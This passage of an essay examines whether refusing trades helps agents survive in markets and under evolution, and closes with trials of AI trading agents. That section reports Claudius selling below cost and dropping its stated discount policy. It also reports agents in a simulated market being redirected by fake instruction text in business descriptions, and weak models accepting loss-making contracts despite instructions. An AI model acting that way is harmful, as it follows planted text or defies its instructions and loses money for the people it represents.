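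Suppose a farmer thinks the chance of a drought is between 20% and 60%, and the true chance is 40%. As long as a drought would hurt her, her worst case is a 60% chance, so she trades as if the chance were 60% and pays too much for insurance. Once she is fully insured, a 60% chance is no worse for her than a 20% chance, so her caution no longer distorts her trades.

But her neighbours can insure her cheaply only if droughts don't hit everyone at once. An economy has aggregate risk if its total output is uncertain. Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, explain that markets drive out Condie's cautious traders when aggregate risk persists. They also point out that this result doesn't settle what happens to cautious traders in general, because his are extremely cautious and, unlike their competitors, don't know the true probabilities.

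In their own model, all traders have the same discount factor and the same correct information. The weather depends on probabilities that are random, and traders know how likely each set of probabilities is. They can buy securities that pay in particular weather, but none that pay when a particular set of probabilities applies. Some traders are expected-utility maximizers and don't mind this extra uncertainty, while others dislike it to varying degrees.

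If the probabilities are drawn only once, traders learn them from experience and the cautious ones survive. If the probabilities are redrawn repeatedly and there is aggregate risk, survival depends on how a trader's caution changes as the trader becomes better off. The published version of the paper, Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2014), finds that cautious traders vanish if their caution stays the same or increases. If it decreases, and uncertainty also makes them save enough, they survive and drive out the expected-utility maximizers. The 2012 version had shown only that some traders of this kind have a chance of surviving.

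In this model, caution makes traders act as if they had the wrong probabilities, which costs them wealth, but it can also make them save more, especially when they are poor. As a rough illustration, suppose the distorted probabilities cost a trader 1% of her relative wealth each period. If caution also makes her save as if her discount factor were 0.97 instead of 0.95, the extra saving adds about 2%, so her relative wealth still grows.

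A strong dislike of losses seems more dangerous. Beker cites a 2012 result by David Easley and Liyan Yang that loss-averse investors can't survive among investors who have a certain standard form of preferences and no loss aversion.

All of these traders buy and sell, if only to insure themselves. An agent who follows Mandler's rule leaves the status quo only for something she prefers, so she may not trade at all. Suppose two farmers care only about their average harvest and both think the chance of a wet year is between 30% and 70%. If their harvests are fixed, they will never bet with each other, because at any probability in that range, one farmer's expected gain is the other's expected loss.

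*Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2018) shows that such people are likely to trade after all if they can choose what to produce. In the invented example below, the farmers have identical land and can't rank the three ways of planting it, so one happens to grow rice and the other millet.

| Sacks of grain per farmer | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
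| Plants only rice | 9 | 3 |
| Plants only millet | 3 | 9 |
| Plants some of each | 7 | 7 |

If both plant some of each, together they produce 14 sacks in any weather instead of 12. The millet farmer can then give the rice farmer three sacks in wet years and receive three in dry ones. The rice farmer ends up with 10 sacks in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, and the millet farmer has the reverse. Each is a sack better off whatever the weather, so Mandler's rule lets them both accept, while an agent that refuses every offer would still be growing one crop.

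### Dealers who compete for the same victim

Omohundro expected adversaries to take all the money from any agent with inconsistent preferences. But if several adversaries want the same agent's money, they have to compete by offering her better terms.

*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives an example of a consumer who will receive 3 units of goods today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Each day, she gives later consumption half as much weight as consumption that day. She wrongly believes that tomorrow she will care equally about the two days that remain.

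| Goods on days 1, 2 and 3 | With a single dealer | With competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On day 1, she wants to even out what she has on the last two days, and on day 2 she wants to undo this. If there is only one dealer, he can charge her almost as much as each change is worth to her, so after two trades she has less on every day than she started with. If dealers compete, they offer her the best terms they can afford, so she still changes her mind but loses nothing by it.

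Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that this holds generally. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, the goods she started with. Consumers may have any beliefs about their future behaviour. Their preferences may change over time but must be time-separable, meaning the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on consumption on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* replaces this requirement with a different condition on how tastes change.

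The theorem also assumes that trading is free. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that transaction costs make such losses plausible, but only for agents who misjudge their own future behaviour.

The theorem doesn't cover people like the dean's candidate, whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment, but competition should help her too. If ten deans offer the same swaps and each swap costs a dean $1 in paperwork, the price of a swap should fall from $20 to about $1. Going once around the cycle, which takes three swaps, will then cost her about $3 instead of $60.

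This weakens Omohundro's argument, because adversaries who must compete for an inconsistent agent can't take much from her and so put little pressure on her to become consistent. It also removes much of the reason to refuse trades, since the $15 the candidate makes by selling a bicycle now pays for five laps instead of a quarter of one.

Competition protects people from some mistakes better than others. Laibson imagines someone who thinks eating an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for one. His mistake costs him nothing in an ordinary market, where apples have the same price for everyone. But if he thinks only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge him far more than the usual price.

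Free trade can also leave people worse off when nobody cheats them. Suppose Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3, and this time she knows that tomorrow she will move some consumption from day 3 to day 2, whatever she does now. So she consumes more today and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. She still has 6 units in total, but by her preferences on each of the three days, she was better off with her original units. Refusing all trades would have protected her. A binding contract on day 1 could do the same, though Laibson warns that it would have to be complex and that a third party might help her get out of it.

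Hidden fees survive competition as well. Laibson once looked up the cheapest printer on a manufacturer's website. It cost $29.99 with its first set of cartridges, but four years of ink at the recommended usage would have cost another $2,400.

His explanation uses a bank whose careless customers pay fees that its careful customers avoid. Suppose an account costs any bank $100 a year to provide, half the customers pay $90 in fees, and the other half spend $20 worth of effort avoiding them. Competition pushes the basic price down to $55, because the fees bring in an average of $45 per customer. The account then costs careless customers $145 and careful ones $75, including their effort. No bank gains by warning the careless customers. If a rival that charges a flat $100 explained the fees to them, they would stay with their current bank and avoid the fees, because that would cost them only $75.

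A careless customer could escape the fees by refusing to open an account, but she would do better to read the price list.

### Do people become less reluctant with experience?

Mandler saw no reason to expect people to stop sticking with the status quo over time. Psychologists and economists have studied whether they do in experiments on the endowment effect, the reluctance of owners to sell.

In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published experiments in which they gave coffee mugs to half of a group of Cornell students and let them sell the mugs to the other half. Because chance decided who got a mug, about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands. The students sold at most four mugs in any of the four rounds, and no later round had more sales than the first. The median owner wanted $5.25, about twice what the median buyer would pay. The same students traded tokens with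 a fixed cash value without trouble, so they understood how the market worked.

The participants in the mug experiments were all new to trading mugs. John List (2003) went to a sports-card show, gave each participant one of two souvenirs at random, and offered to exchange it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. Around 45% of professional dealers accepted, but only 23% of ordinary collectors did. Among the collectors, 47% of those with the most trading experience accepted, compared with only 7% of the rest.

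Experience may not have caused this difference, because people who don't mind parting with things may be more likely to take up trading. List therefore ran another experiment, published in 2011, in which he randomly chose some inexperienced collectors and arranged for them to trade more. They became more willing to exchange what they had.

Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard (2010) tested what kind of experience makes people less reluctant to trade. In the first stage, some participants could trade their goods or keep them, while others had to trade or lose them. Both groups later received new goods and could choose freely whether to trade. Those who had been free to choose in the first stage were still reluctant, while those who had been forced to trade were not. Engelmann and Hollard concluded that people are wary of trading itself, perhaps because they fear a bad deal or a hidden cost.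 Fetchenhauer and Dunning's suspicious people similarly avoided the experiences that would have reassured them. A market that people can avoid may therefore do little to reduce the reluctance of those most afraid of trading.

Other researchers doubt that the endowment effect is mainly about ownership. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs disappeared when they trained participants carefully, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the procedure in 2011 and also found no gap for mugs, but they found one for lotteries, so training doesn't seem to remove the gap for every kind of item.

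People who have more contact with markets are sometimes less willing to trade. Coren Apicella and colleagues (2014) offered simple exchanges to the Hadza, a group of hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Those in isolated camps showed no endowment effect, while those who lived closer to markets and tourists tended to keep whatever they had received. This is compatible with List's results, because even his inexperienced collectors had lived among shops all their lives. But Hadza who move closer to a market town change much more than how often they trade, so it is hard to tell what made them more attached to their belongings.

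## Can evolution favour reluctance to trade?

Market selection moves wealth between agents, while evolution changes how many agents follow each policy. A policy spreads if the people who follow it raise more children, or if their neighbours see them doing well and copy them. So a family that refuses every trade could keep all it owns and still die out if families that trade raise more children on the same land.

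Whole populations that don't trade probably lose out in this way. But in some models refusers survive indefinitely among cheats, and in others evolution favours people who are slightly too reluctant to trade.

### Trade and the Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Eurasia for at least 200,000 years and died out 30,000 to 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans arrived. Horan, Bulte and Shogren (2005), in *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion*, suggested that modern humans displaced the Neanderthals by trading.

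Horan and colleagues start from the biological rule that when two populations live on the same food, the one better at turning it into offspring eventually displaces the other. They suppose that Neanderthals were better at this, so humans should have died out. But if the humans divide up their work and trade with one another, they can displace the Neanderthals instead.

Suppose a band of two adults needs meat and clothing in equal amounts. In a day, one can produce four units of meat or two of clothing, and the other two of meat or four of clothing. If each spends half the day on each task, the band produces three units of each. If each does only the task he is better at and they trade, it produces four of each. A rival band whose members are 20% better at both tasks but don't trade produces 3.6 of each.

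Given enough time, a much smaller advantage would suffice. If the two groups started out equal and the traders' numbers grew 1% faster per generation, the traders would outnumber their rivals by more than 50 to 1 after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years.

This also makes the theory hard to confirm, because any other 1% advantage would have had the same effect. J. C. Flores (1998) had already modelled the extinction without trade, by giving Neanderthals the same fertility as modern humans but a higher death rate. Economists who have modelled the extinction since then treat trade as one of several possible causes.

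Commentators were sceptical. Salon's *The paleoeconomic case for free trade* (2006) questioned applying economic theory to Neanderthals when it is imprecise even about living people. Econlib, an economics website, complained that the paper had too much mathematics for its evidence. Shogren's evidence included raw materials that early humans had brought in over long distances. Archaeologists can often tell where a stone or shell came from, but they have a harder time telling whether its last owner traded for it, received it as a gift or collected it themselves.

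Trade may not have been inevitable even for humans. In Horan, Bulte and Shogren (2008), *Coevolution of human speech and trade*, speech makes trade easier and trade makes speech more useful, so a population can end up with both or neither. They think speech and trade were both fairly likely to develop in a species that evolved in Africa, where the climate supported relatively dense populations.

These models compare whole populations, but a lone refuser in a trading band also does worse if the neighbours are honest. In the invented band, the better hunter has two units of meat and one of clothing if he works alone, and two of each if he trades. But if his partner takes the meat and delivers nothing, he has no clothing and would have done better alone.

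### Loners among cheats

In 1755, Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who could either join a stag hunt or catch a hare alone. The stag hunt needs a group, and each member is tempted to skip the work and still share the meal. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, studied a similar choice in a public goods game with three types of player.

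Cooperators join a group and pay $1 each into a common pot. Defectors join but pay nothing. An organizer multiplies the pot by some number and divides it equally among everyone who joined. Loners refuse to join and earn a small fixed income. If only one person joins, there is no game and she earns the loner's income. Players don't remember earlier rounds and can't recognise defectors.

Suppose the organizer invites five people at random and triples the pot, and a loner earns $1. If two of the five are cooperators, two are defectors and one is a loner, the pot of $2 becomes $6, and each of the four players receives $1.50. The defectors keep the full $1.50, but the cooperators each paid in $1, so they gain only 50 cents. The loner therefore earns more than a cooperator and less than a defector.

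| Cooperators, defectors and loners invited | Each cooperator gains | Each defector gains | Each loner gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | $1.40 | $2.40 | – |
| 2, 2, 1 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $1 |
| 0, 4, 1 | – | $0 | $1 |
| 2, 0, 3 | $2.00 | – | $1 |
| 1, 1, 3 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $1 |
| 0, 2, 3 | – | $0 | $1 |

A defector gains $1 more than a cooperator in the same group, so defectors spread when almost everyone cooperates. Once defectors are common, joining a group earns a player almost nothing, so loners spread. When almost everyone is a loner, the few groups that form are mostly pairs, and a player in a pair earns more by cooperating than by defecting.

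The reason is that a cooperator gets back a share of her own payment. In a group of five, each dollar she pays returns 60 cents to her, but in a pair it returns $1.50. If players meet in pairs and half of them are cooperators, a cooperator gains $2 half the time and 50 cents the other half, an average of $1.25. A defector gains $1.50 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 75 cents. Cooperators therefore spread. Their success attracts more players, so the groups grow and defectors return.

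*Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) proves that over a full cycle all three types earn the loner's income on average. In the model, a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average payoff. After a full cycle, its share is back where it started, so its growth rate must have averaged zero. Each type's average payoff over the cycle therefore equals the population's. Since loners always earn $1, the other two types must also average $1.

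The population cycles around a balance point where the three shares would stay constant. The table gives this point for groups of up to five, calculated from their formulas.

| Pot multiplied by | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 83% | 14% | 3% | $1 |
| 3 | 46% | 27% | 27% | $1 |
| 4 | 20% | 27% | 53% | $1 |

In the middle row, about 5% of the time a defector finds nobody else willing to play and earns the loner's $1. When a game goes ahead, he also averages $1. A more productive project draws in more players, but so many of them are defectors that nobody is better off. If the multiplier is 2 or less, the population has no balance point and keeps returning to almost all loners after brief bursts of cooperation.

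So in this model, loners earn no less than people who always cooperate or always defect. They do earn less than a player who watches the cycle, joins while defectors are scarce and then drops out. But if everyone switches to whatever currently earns the most, the cycles shrink and the population settles at the balance point, where the return from joining is again $1.

Dirk Semmann, Hans-Jürgen Krambeck and Manfred Milinski (2003) tested the cycle on people. They let participants stay out of a public goods game and manipulated what participants saw of other people's decisions. When defectors seemed to be the most common type, staying out soon became the most popular choice. Cooperation became the most popular choice when loners seemed most common, and defection when cooperators did. On average, cooperation stayed at a substantial level, whereas in ordinary public goods experiments it usually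 drops quickly to almost zero. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* takes this as confirmation of the cycles. The experiment is good evidence of how people react at each stage, but weaker evidence that a real population would go on cycling for generations.

Loners do less well when players deal only with their neighbours. Hauert and colleagues also placed players on a grid, where cooperators can form clusters and mostly meet one another. If everyone has to play, cooperators survive only if the multiplier is at least about 3.9. If players can refuse, cooperators survive at any multiplier above 2, because loners limit the spread of defectors. Above about 4.2, cooperation pays so well that the loners die out. At low multipliers, the average payoff falls below $1, so the population would be better off without the game.

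Other types can also displace loners if players can identify defectors. In later simulations with a fourth type, which cooperates and gives up some of its payoff to punish defectors, the punishers usually dominated after a few swings in the population.

### Toughness that the other side can see

A tough bargainer, unlike a loner, refuses only offers that don't give her enough. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, argue that evolution can favour a bargainer who is tougher than her real interests warrant. If her opponent notices her toughness, he will adjust to it, and she may end up with more. They find that, for an important class of bargaining procedures, the population eventually consists of moderately tough people.

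Suppose Tom values Ruth's bicycle more than she does, by an amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. Both know the amount, and they normally choose a price that splits it equally. But when Ruth bargains, she sincerely feels the bicycle is worth more to her than it is. Tom can see this and has to bargain as if her feeling were accurate. The gains in the table are averages over all their meetings, including those that end without a sale.

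| Ruth overvalues the bicycle by | Sales that go ahead | Ruth's average gain | Tom's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $25 | $25 |
| $10 | 90% | $29 | $20 |
| $33 | 67% | $33 | $11 |
| $50 | 50% | $31 | $6 |
| $100 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

Overvaluing the bicycle by $10 raises the price of each completed sale by $5, and Ruth loses only sales that would have earned her less than $5. A little toughness therefore increases her total profit. Once she overvalues the bicycle by more than $33, further toughness loses her more in missed sales than it gains in higher prices, and at $100 she sells nothing. Like a margin, toughness eliminates the least valuable trades first, but it also improves the price of the rest.

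Buyers can also become tough, by undervaluing what they are about to buy. If both sides evolve, each ends up distorting its values by $25. Half of the worthwhile sales then fail, and each side averages $18.75 instead of the $25 it would get if neither were tough. But a side that returned to accurate values alone would earn even less, since a seller who did so would average only about $14 against a tough buyer.

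Toughness only works like this if other players can see it. Poulsen's *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) examines the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. If Tom, the proposer, can't tell who is tough, he might offer everyone $1 out of $100. Tough players die out because they reject the dollar that soft players accept. If Tom can see that someone has committed herself to rejecting low offers, he has a reason to offer her more.

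Poulsen also studied a game in which both players make demands in two stages. Tough behaviour survives in this game and can waste almost all of the surplus. A population whose members are only holding out for better terms can therefore lose nearly as much as one that refuses to trade.

Paying people to reach agreement may make them bargain harder, as Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004) warn in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*. Suppose a government adds $20 to the gains from every bicycle sale. If buyers and sellers kept distorting their values by $25 each, the share of worthwhile sales that go ahead would rise from 50% to 70%. But because a sale is now less likely to fail, each side gains by increasing its distortion to $30, and the share rises only to 60%.

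### Growing attached to one's goods

Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2003), in *Learning to Like What You Have*, use a similar idea to explain the endowment effect. In their model, people from two groups meet to barter. Each group has only one kind of good, but a mixture of the two is better for survival. People may develop an extra liking for whatever they own, and their trading partners can tell whether they have it.

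Suppose a fisher has a basket of fish and a farmer has a basket of grain. Each person's health is the square root of the share of the fish she eats plus the square root of the share of the grain she eats. If they don't trade, each has a health of 1. If they swap half the fish for half the grain, each has about 1.41. A fisher who is attached to her fish judges a meal by her health plus a weight times the share of the fish she keeps. The two agree on the exchange that maximizes the product of their perceived gains, a standard rule for predicting bargains.

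| Weight of the fisher's attachment | Fish she gives | Grain she receives | Her health | The farmer's health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 47% | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 19% | 36% | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 2% | 12% | 1.34 | 1.07 |

Attachment leaves the fisher with too much fish and too little grain, but it also makes her harder to satisfy, so the farmer gives more grain for each fish. With a weight of 1, she receives almost twice as much grain per fish as she would without attachment. With a weight of 10, she receives even more grain per fish, but she trades so little that she is worse off than she would be without attachment.

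Huck and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of such health functions, a small attachment always beats none. People who prefer what they don't own die out, and a population without any attachment isn't stable. Like toughness, attachment makes everyone worse off if everyone has it. If both the fisher and the farmer have a weight of 1, each gives up only 11% of her basket and has a health of 1.27.

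The agents in the model always trade something, however attached they are to what they have, because the model makes the first mouthful of a food they lack extremely valuable. This assumption is reasonable for essential foods, but less so for a second bicycle.

In *Evolutionary Origin of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella and colleagues reported no endowment effect in isolated Hadza camps, which is hard for this account to explain. If attachment were a trait inherited from ancient barter, it should have appeared there too. Huck and colleagues also allow that people may learn their preferences from one another. That version fits better with the reluctance of Hadza who lived closer to markets, but it doesn't explain why experienced card dealers are so willing to swap.

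### Attachment that cancels out optimism

Attachment may survive even when others can't see it, if people also make the opposite mistake. *The Endowment Effect as Blessing* (Frenkel, Heller and Teper, 2017) pairs attachment with cursedness, a tendency to overlook why other people are willing to trade. The term comes from the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction has often bid too much.

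Suppose two strangers each own an item worth between $20 and $120 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Only the owner knows its value. Each item is worth 50% more to the other person, and they swap if both agree.

People tend to keep their best things, so the items on offer are worse than average. If everyone offers only items worth less than $60, those items are worth an average of $40 to their owners and $60 to whoever receives them. A sensible trader therefore sets her limit at $60. An optimist forgets that others hold back their best things. She expects an average item, which is worth $70 to its owner and $105 to her, so she offers anything worth less than $105.

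The right amount of attachment cancels out this mistake. *The Endowment Effect as a Blessing* (Frenkel, Heller and Teper, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, gives a formula for that amount. In this example, that much attachment makes the optimist feel that her $60 item is worth $105, so she sets the same limit as the sensible trader. The table shows how four kinds of trader do among sensible ones.

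| Trader | Offers items worth less than | Average gain per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bias | $60 | $3.20 |
| Optimistic only | $105 | −$0.85 |
| Attached only | Never offers anything | $0 |
| Both biases | $60 | $3.20 |

The trader with only the attachment bias refuses every trade. She does better than the optimist but much worse than a trader with both biases, who trades exactly as often as someone with neither.

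In real life, the biases may also do harm outside barter. If they do even occasional harm there, and children inherit everything from a single parent, the descendants of one unbiased newcomer will eventually take over. But if children can inherit each trait from a different parent, some of the newcomer's descendants will be optimistic without being attached, or attached without being optimistic. These descendants do badly at barter, which slows the spread of unbiased people. Frenkel and colleagues find that the population then loses its biases only in very small steps. If the biases do harm in one interaction out of a thousand instead of one out of a hundred, losing them takes roughly ten times as long. The same argument applies to pupils who pick up different habits from different teachers.

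How much a sensible trader should refuse depends on how much there is to gain from trading. If each item is worth the same to both people, she should refuse every swap. Whatever limit people set on the value of what they offer, the items on offer are worth less on average than the best of them, so the owners of the best items withdraw, and this continues until nothing is left. If items are worth 25% more to the other person, she should offer her item only if it is among the worst 13% of those she might own. At 50% more, she should offer it if it is among the worst 40%, and above about 71%, she should offer any item.

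*The evolution of the endowment effect* (2020) argues that a general bias against trade can evolve because a partner's eagerness to swap is evidence that you already have the better item. In its model, evolution favours the bias when values are very uncertain and the average gain from trade is small. An animal could have the bias without understanding what its partner is thinking. The model may also explain why researchers rarely see an endowment effect in exchanges between species. The two sides need very different things, so both gain a lot by trading.

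### Living alone and choosing partners

How well a refuser does in these models depends partly on what she can earn alone. If Rousseau's hare is worth nothing, catching it is no better than joining a group of defectors. Nobody has a reason to hunt stags if the hare is worth at least as much as a hunter gains from a fully cooperative hunt, which is $2 when the pot triples.

Between these limits, a higher payoff for loners raises the share of cooperators among the remaining players at the balance point, but doesn't increase the share of loners. This is because defectors need more cooperators around them to earn as much as a loner. With a tripled pot, half of the remaining players cooperate when a loner earns $1, and three-quarters do when a loner earns $1.50.

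The number of exploiters matters too. In a full group of five with a tripled pot, a cooperator earns more than a loner's $1 only if at most one of the other four defects. With two defectors she gains only 80 cents, so she should stay out if she expects two or more.

The case for both loners and tough bargainers is weaker when traders can choose their partners. Huck and colleagues assume that traders had little choice, because ancient tribes often travelled huge distances to trade. But if Ann lives next door to Ruth and has a similar bicycle, Tom can buy from whichever of them is less stubborn. Each then gains by being slightly more accommodating than the other, until neither is very tough. Cooperators who could recognise one another would gain even more from choosing their partners. With a tripled pot, they would make $2 each, twice the loner's income, while defectors could play only with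 each other and would earn nothing.

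## What happens when AI agents buy and sell?

A policy's drawbacks take generations to appear through evolution, but a developer can put the same AI agent in the same market hundreds of times and measure what it gained, lost and missed. Since 2025, companies and universities have run many such trials with language models such as Claude and GPT, which can write messages, search the web and agree to deals.

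No trial has compared agents told to decline every offer, or every unsolicited one, with identical agents that had no such rule. But several trials have measured how much agents lost on bad deals and how much they missed by passing up good ones.

### A shop with a generous manager

In spring 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, found suppliers, set the prices and dealt by text message with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

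Claudius lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. Its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into offering discounts, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving some items away. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

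Each sale below cost was a bad deal by itself, so these losses didn't come from a money pump. Claudius could have seen that each deal was bad by comparing the price with the cost.

Claudius also passed up good deals. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It could have made up to $85, before any delivery charge. It raised a price because of high demand only once, by 45 cents. Anthropic doesn't give totals for either kind of loss, so it isn't clear which was larger.

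A shop that bought and sold nothing would have kept its opening balance and finished the month with more money than Claudius. But a manager who sold the drinks and refused to sell cubes below cost would have done better than either. Caution was not why Claudius ignored the $100 offer, since it was far too trusting with everyone else. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too eager to grant requests.

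### Did stricter procedures lose sales?

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) continued with newer Claude models, better tools and more shops. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering.

It also got a boss, a second Claude model nicknamed Seymour Cash, which announced that all financial decisions would need its approval and that it would allow no price with a profit margin below 50%. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items by half. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency towards customers as it denied. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash.

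So a strict rule doesn't help much if the agent enforcing it is as easily persuaded as the agent it supervises. Blanket refusal could have the same problem. The candidate in the dean's office was safe because she never made an exception, but a language model told never to make an exception might still make one for a customer who argued well.

Anthropic had more success when it made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Prices tended to rise and waits got longer, but weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared.

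Some customers probably didn't buy because they would have had to pay more or wait longer, but Anthropic doesn't report how many. The models and tools were also improving, so it's unclear how much of the profit came from the procedures. Losing sales may even have helped. Suppose Claudius used to sell 20 cubes a week at a loss of $10 each, and after checking its costs it sells only eight, at a profit of $10 each. It would go from losing $200 a week to making $80.

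### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

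An order that meets all the customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of the dishes, and her gain is that value minus the price she pays. If the dishes cost $20 on average and her agent finds them for $17 at a suitable restaurant, she gains $23. If the restaurant doesn't have the live music she asked for, the meal is worth nothing and she loses $17. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' gains.

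When the researchers showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. When the agents had to search on their own, the leading commercial models still did better than a customer who buys the right dishes as cheaply as possible without checking for music or seating. Qwen3-14b, a smaller model, did badly in both cases. It sometimes quit before paying and sometimes bought far too much.

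The agents did worse when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

The agents also rarely compared proposals. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. This does no harm if all the proposals are equally good, but a restaurant that knows about the habit can answer quickly and charge more.

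The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions by inventing awards and reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or including text disguised as an official instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to fool, and the fake instructions often redirected all their payments to the cheating businesses.

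Yet in some tests Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time. An agent can therefore be very hard to trick and still miss gains because it stops looking for better offers too soon.

### Holding out for too much

Other agents miss gains by asking for too much. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), ten models traded in several kinds of market. One was an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each an instance of the same model. Each trader named one price and couldn't change it. In one version, the traders knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that some of the models captured.

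| Model | Traders know only the rankings | Traders know the exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Suppose a seller with a cost of $30 learns that a buyer would pay up to $90. She asks for $85, but the buyer, who knows her cost, offers only $35, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $60. Like the tough bargainers in evolutionary models, these agents weren't avoiding trade, but they still lost value by failing to agree. They might have recovered some of it if they could have made new offers, as Gode and Sunder's random traders could.

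The same models sometimes made the opposite mistake. When two agents bargained over one item and neither knew anything about the other's value, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer worse than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations. It never did so when both values were known. In the auction, by contrast, better information caused missed deals.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) measure both kinds of loss on the same scale. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew more than the seller about likely demand, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. They lost the other 4.6% in three ways.

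| Cause | Share of the possible gains lost |
|---|---|
| The agents agreed on poor terms | 2.89% |
| The agents failed to agree | 1.11% |
| One agent accepted a contract that it should have expected to lose money on | 0.56% |

Failed deals cost twice as much as loss-making ones. But these figures combine both firms' results, so if a buyer overpays by $1,000, the seller's gain cancels the loss. A firm that cares only about its own profit would have more reason to worry about loss-making contracts than the table shows.

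Nearly all of those contracts involved the weakest models. At least one side accepted an expected loss in 19.2% of negotiations between weak models, 0.6% between mid-range models and none between the best ones, even though every agent had instructions not to. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking whether weak agents' deals are profitable. This is the same rule against losses that Gode and Sunder gave their traders, and it blocks only bad deals. The firm must know what a contract is worth to it, which was easy here because the prompt included the profit formula.

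Slow bargaining lost the agents more than any of these mistakes did. They took about three rounds to agree, while in theory rational negotiators would need 1.25. If the gains from trade shrink with every round, as they might when goods go out of season, the delay would use up between a fifth and a third of them.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, came closest to refusing too much. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it as a merchant negotiating with suppliers in 192 situations. The model walked away from 66% of them and missed 80% of the available profit. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29%, and a simple program that conceded a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each round missed 50%.

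Some of GPT-4o-mini's refusals were probably right, because the test's usual mix includes situations where no good deal is possible. But 32.6% of the deals it made lost money. Refusing most offers gave it little protection because it was bad at choosing which ones to refuse.

In a longer version, merchants paid running costs in every period. The five strongest models never went bankrupt, but GPT-4o-mini did in half of its sessions. Each model seems to have had only four sessions, and the results don't show whether missed deals or bad ones contributed more to GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcies.

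### Telling an agent to be careful

One trial, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), did vary how wary the agents were. It studied a common online scam in which the seller offers free furniture, asks for $70 in advance for delivery and never delivers. Ten models each played both roles, and the buyers had one of four personalities, from trusting to guarded. A guarded buyer didn't want to send money to strangers and would pay in advance only if the seller seemed traceable, for example through a full name or phone number.

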